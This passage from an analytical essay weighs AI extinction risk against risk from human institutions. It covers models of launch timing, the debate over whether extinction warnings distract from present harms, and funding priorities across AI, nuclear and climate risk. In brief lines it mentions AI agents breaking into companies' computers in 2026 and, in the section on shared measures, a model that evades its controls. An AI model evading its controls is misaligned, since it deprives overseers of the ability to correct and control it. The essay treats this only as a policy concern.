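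If all the danger came from being at a certain level of technology, faster progress could reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, even if it made the present more dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines that case separately from the one in which each new technology brings its own risk. If these step risks are large enough, hurrying no longer helps, and time to prepare becomes valuable.

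### When delay pays

A simple calculation needs only four quantities. Let *h* be the yearly risk of extinction before advanced AI, *h′* the yearly risk after it, *p* the one-time risk of extinction from the transition, and *d* the amount by which a year of preparation lowers *p*.

If people launch advanced AI now, they survive the transition with probability 1 − *p* and the following year with probability 1 − *h′*. If they wait a year, they survive that year with probability 1 − *h* and then the transition with probability 1 − *p* + *d*. After that, both groups face the same yearly risk. Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival when

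(1 − *h*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *h′*)

which rearranges to

*d* > (1 − *p*)(*h* − *h′*)/(1 − *h*)

Since *h* is small, the divisor is almost 1, so the condition is roughly *d* > (1 − *p*)(*h* − *h′*). The left side is the safety people gain by waiting. The right side is the protection they give up, counted only for cases where the transition would have gone well.

If *p* is 10%, *h* is 0.1% and *h′* is 0.02%, the right side is 0.9 × 0.08%. Delay is then worthwhile only if the risk of the transition falls by more than about 0.07 percentage points a year. The table keeps *p* at 10% and changes the other two risks.

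| Yearly risk before AI (*h*) | Yearly risk after AI (*h′*) | Yearly fall in *p* needed for delay to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 0% | 0.007 points |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | None |

The first row uses the median estimates of the XPT's superforecasters, which imply about a 0.6% chance of extinction from causes other than AI by 2100. At that level of risk, almost any useful preparation justifies the delay. In the last row, AI makes the other risks worse, so delay is worthwhile even if preparation achieves nothing.

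In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers a transition risk *p* that falls by a tenth of its level each year, so each year of waiting removes less risk than the last. If *h* is 0.1% and no risk remains after a successful launch, the best time to launch is when *p* reaches about 1%. With the 0.02% of later risk from the example above, that threshold drops to about 0.8%, which a transition risk starting at 10% would reach in 24 years.

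### A case for speed that depends on institutions

Someone who thinks institutions are very dangerous will choose a high value for *h*, which favours building AI sooner. At 1% a year, humanity would have about a 48% chance of lasting from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 without advanced AI. If people could launch it immediately, with a 10% risk at launch and a 0.02% risk each year afterwards, the chance would be 89%. So a person can believe that institutions are the larger threat and conclude that the world needs superintelligence quickly.

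This reasoning treats *p* and *h′* as facts about the technology, but they also depend on the same institutions, which would build the AI and decide how to use it. If governments are so reckless that they run a 1% risk of extinction every year, they may also skip safety tests and use the finished systems in their wars. Suppose this raises the transition risk to 40% and leaves the later risk at 0.8% a year. The chance of surviving to the end of 2100 is then about 33% with AI, lower than the 48% without it.

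Recklessness in one area doesn't prove recklessness in another. American forces have had dozens of serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and none caused a nuclear explosion, partly because engineers designed the weapons to prevent one. AI developers might be similarly careful even while their governments handle crises badly. But anyone who wants to speed up AI development needs a reason to expect such care, and companies under pressure from rivals have given only mixed evidence of it.

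Bad institutions may also waste the time a delay provides. If *d* is zero and AI would lower the yearly risk at all, launching now is better than launching next year, though not launching this century may be better than either. Binder points out that a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end, so any gamble eventually becomes worth taking. That holds only if nobody ever makes the institutions safer. Ord expects gradual progress to make the dangers of AI visible, which could lead the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. Preparation would then become more productive over time.

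Governments may also use the wrong value of *h* because, as Binder notes, most of them care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would launch once the transition risk fell to about 9%, even if humanity would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%. Sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, because a frightened government that would otherwise have held back might then launch.

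### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would be best for people already alive, setting aside the survival of the species. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of age and disease, and a superintelligence might cure both.

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

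(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so any risk below about 97% passes. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When Bostrom allows for delay, his result is close to the rule above with a different *h*. A person with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, and AI would reduce it to 0.07%. With a transition risk of 10%, waiting is then worthwhile only if that risk falls by at least about 2.2 percentage points a year. If it falls by a tenth of its level each year, or one percentage point at first, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula. In the calculation for the survival of the species, the best wait was 24 years with the same transition risk and rate of progress. Under his formula, the best wait is about eight months if the transition risk starts at 20% and nine years if it starts at 50%.

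So his case for speed rests mostly on deaths from ageing, and tells us little about how dangerous institutions are. The main exception is pollution, which causes about one in seven of those daily deaths. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so giving them priority would shorten the best delay further. The best delay is longer for people who value extra centuries less than their next few decades. It is also longer for people who discount the future by 3% a year, if life after AI would be longer but no better.

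His more detailed models divide the time into two stages. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once it exists but before its owners release it widely, researchers can test the AGI itself, and he expects safety to improve quickly for some months and then more slowly. He therefore recommends moving fast towards AGI and pausing briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would keep the pause short partly because nearly finished systems could spread new weapons or provoke a war in the meantime.

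In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Haggstrom suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the gamble. He cites no survey, but his point about consent doesn't depend on one, because a few companies or governments would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for herself.

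Bostrom accepts part of this. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but put it off and may never do it. He warns that the best timing overall depends on factors he left out. The relevance of the paper's answer therefore depends on how far one accepts its decision to count only existing people.

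He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it exempted national security, research would move into the armed forces. Some countries might cheat, and strict enforcement might require so much control that it led towards a totalitarian world. He thinks it is safer for the leading developer to pause on its own and use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. These are mostly predictions about how institutions would behave, so anyone who distrusts institutions has reason to worry that either a launch or a pause would be badly run.

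## Whether attention to one risk takes it from the other

People who fear human institutions compete with people who fear AI for newspaper pages, parliamentary time and charitable money. Some critics therefore object to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, whether or not the warnings are true. They argue that these warnings help AI companies and leave more pressing problems unsolved.

### The distraction argument

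In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, called the extinction story a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

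Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument, here slightly shortened:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
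3. Therefore it distracts people from that harm.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, relied more on timing. They accepted that a future AI might wipe out humanity, but said a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems might kill everyone, the executives among them should have been closing their data centres. The three thought most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, whereas people could already act against the inequality and abuse of power that AI was making worse. They also feared that rules against future rogue AI would strengthen the companies that asked for them.

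The point about timing has weakened since 2023, because AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected and, in July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers. A distant danger can also be urgent if the remedy takes long to prepare. But the worry about who benefits from the rules doesn't depend on how soon the danger arrives.

### Objections to the premises

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction causes any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

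Executives have a large say in AI policy, as they do in most industries, but tobacco and energy firms used their influence to play down dangers. Many people with no stake in AI companies also signed the 2023 statement. If anything, warnings of extinction are a reason to regulate the companies now.

The evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks is also weak. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the pictures unacceptable. That July, whistleblowers complained to an American regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted the public to worry about future risks would be unlikely to stop its staff from reporting them.

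Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. In September 2025, however, he signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he signed one on companion chatbots, after several teenagers' suicides. California's legislature, at least, was able to address both subjects in one session.

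As for the second premise, attention to one danger can increase attention to another. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price makes a similar reply to the *Nature* editorial, asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, which someone worried about AI takeover may consider useless.

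These objections show that the critics assumed cause and effect without demonstrating it. But a handful of bills and two companies are too small a sample to show that distraction never happens. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The argument and most of the evidence are about distraction from AI's own harms. For a comparison with human institutions, it matters more whether attention to AI distracts people from war, poverty and climate change.

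### Three experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

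Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each. They realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study they asked all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from the control group's.

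| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
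| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because testing many hypotheses makes it likely that some differences will appear by chance. By convention, researchers take a result seriously if *p* is below 0.05.

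Only one of the seven results about immediate harm supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found no such fall. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from its reported figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. In the first study, the existential headlines even made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

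The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

Her caution is right, because participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. Foundations have limited budgets, and a researcher who takes a job in alignment doesn't take one in auditing hospital software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens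 to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested which warnings make people want to act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Unlike rating each message separately, this forces people to choose between dangers.

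Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

If extinction is the theme least likely to make people sign a petition, it seems unlikely to be crowding out jobs and children in the public's mind. But some theme had to come last, and each had only three messages, so a single weak one could pull a theme down, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues, who are campaigners worried about extinction themselves, recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Talking about present harms would then draw attention to distant ones, which is nearly the reverse of the original complaint.

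### Laws and grants

The evidence about institutions is weaker and more mixed. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits this description, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

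President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme dangers. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which hurt efforts to address both kinds of risk.

The newest evidence on policy is the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries' rules. It finds that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas, but that governments still do too little about surveillance, discrimination, intimidation and misinformation. This gives the critics little support, because "safety" in the index mainly covers the reliability and security of ordinary systems. The index also can't show that governments would have done more about surveillance if they had done less about safety. Some governments use surveillance themselves and have their own reasons not to restrict it.

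Early grants show no sign that warnings about extinction drew money away from work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, about four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The extinction warnings may have helped by making AI a topic that donors wanted to fund, or donors may have been responding to ChatGPT.

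### War, poverty and climate

Richards and colleagues, the AI researchers who doubt that a superintelligence would wipe people out, argued that attention to AI could distract from other problems. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. Psychologists have a similar hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. A rival hypothesis is that worry spreads from one threat to the next.

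Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 Britons in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that online discussion of the climate and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic, and calls the overall evidence mixed. These findings could both be true, since people can read and talk less about a threat while still worrying about it.

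If a pandemic that closed schools and offices barely reduced concern about the climate, news about AI probably won't reduce it much either. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The public can hardly have neglected war for a problem it considered less important, though opinion may have changed since the incidents of 2026.

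Causes compete more directly for a single donor's money than for public attention. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both AI safety and malaria prevention, largely from one family's fortune. Money granted to one could have gone to the other.

### Why the larger threat may not deserve the next dollar

Such a donor needs to know how much good an extra dollar would do. Effective altruists often split that question into three factors:

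good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

They call these factors scale (the size of the problem), tractability (how easy it is to make progress on it) and neglectedness (how few resources already go to it).

Suppose nuclear war has an expected loss of 40 million lives and $3 billion a year is spent on reducing that risk, while AI has an expected loss of 20 million lives and $200 million a year is spent on reducing it. Suppose also that each 1% increase in spending on either risk reduces its expected loss by 0.03%, and that a donor has $10 million to give. All these numbers are invented.

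| | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 40 million | 20 million |
| Increase in spending from $10 million | 0.33% | 5% |
| Share of expected deaths prevented | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 4,000 | 30,000 |

In this example, AI is half as large a threat as nuclear war, but money spent on AI safety does 7.5 times as much good because so little is being spent on it already. If the work is only a tenth as effective as assumed, because nobody knows how to make AI safe, the same money prevents 3,000 deaths, fewer than it would if spent on preventing nuclear war.

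Neglectedness can be misleading, since a problem may be short of money because sensible people tried to solve it and gave up. The formula also assumes that early money does the most good, but a half-built treaty inspection system may be useless. Extra effort can even do harm, for instance if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

### What people spend now

Reliable figures for spending are scarce, and they count very different things. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, put global climate finance in 2023 at $1.9 trillion, but much of that is ordinary investment in things like solar farms and electric cars. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $16 billion that year to limit climate change.

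The US government spends around $2.5 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, while foundations have recently given only tens of millions a year to reduce nuclear risk. The nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Supporters of deterrence would count part of that as spending on safety, but the campaign would say all of it funds the danger.

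Charitable funding for AI safety was about $100 million in 2024. Britain put £100 million into its AI safety taskforce in 2023, and companies fund their own safety work but publish no comparable totals. Funding has very probably grown since, which weakens the case that AI is a neglected problem, but it is still tiny compared with funding for climate change.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses the XPT superforecasters' estimates to put a dollar value on reducing each risk, valuing an American life at $7 million and discounting the future by 3% a year. A 1% relative reduction in the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $21 billion to the American government, and the same reduction in the risk from AI would be worth $8.4 billion. For extinction by 2100, the reduction would be worth more for AI ($10.5 billion) than for nuclear weapons ($2 billion).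 According to the post, there are reasons to think these figures are too low. They also leave out the cost of achieving the reductions.

### How the XPT's participants would spend it

The XPT's organisers asked participants, before and after the tournament, to divide three sets of resources between risks. These were $10,000 to add to existing efforts, 100 new researchers who could work on anything, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risk.

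Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of all three, except that superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. AI also got its smallest percentages on the $50 billion question.

Hadshar suggests that the participants thought AI risk was underfunded compared with other risks. Neglectedness mattered for the $10,000 and the researchers, which were added to existing resources, but not for the $50 billion, which started from zero. That would explain why superforecasters gave AI the next dollar even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. Before the tournament, they had put AI first for the $50 billion too, so months of argument with people worried about AI moved them towards nuclear weapons on this question.

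The answers date from 2022. Since then, AI safety has gained funding, nuclear risk work has lost its largest private funder, and AI has advanced faster than the participants expected. The first two changes strengthen the case for prioritising nuclear risk, while the third strengthens the case for prioritising AI, so the same people might answer differently now.

### Measures that serve both aims

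Donors and governments don't always have to choose between the two risks. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce AI's existing harms and can also deal with new ones. Outside auditors with access to a company's systems could look for both biased decisions and dangerous abilities. Whistleblower protection helps employees report a privacy breach or a model that evades its controls. Audits and whistleblower protection also make powerful organisations easier to hold to account, which is much of what people want when they blame human institutions.

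Experts' concerns about the two risks also overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each chose the three areas they feared most for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the centralisation of power and 22% disinformation. States and companies were causing harm in all three areas before advanced AI existed.

Some measures to prevent nuclear war also reduce both threats. If fewer missiles are ready to launch within minutes, leaders have more time to recognise a false alarm, whether it came from a faulty satellite or an AI system.

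Other measures advance one aim at the expense of the other. If a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, outsiders can test it for bias and the company loses some control over the technology, but criminals get the model too and nobody can recall it. Keeping the model private reduces misuse but leaves more power with the company. Strict licensing also leaves more power with the largest firms if only they can afford to comply.

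The sharpest conflict may be between slowing AI and keeping peace. In 2022 the American government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions could preserve an American lead and give the leading laboratories more time for safety tests. But they also antagonise China, whose cooperation the United States needs for any treaty on warheads or agreement to slow AI.
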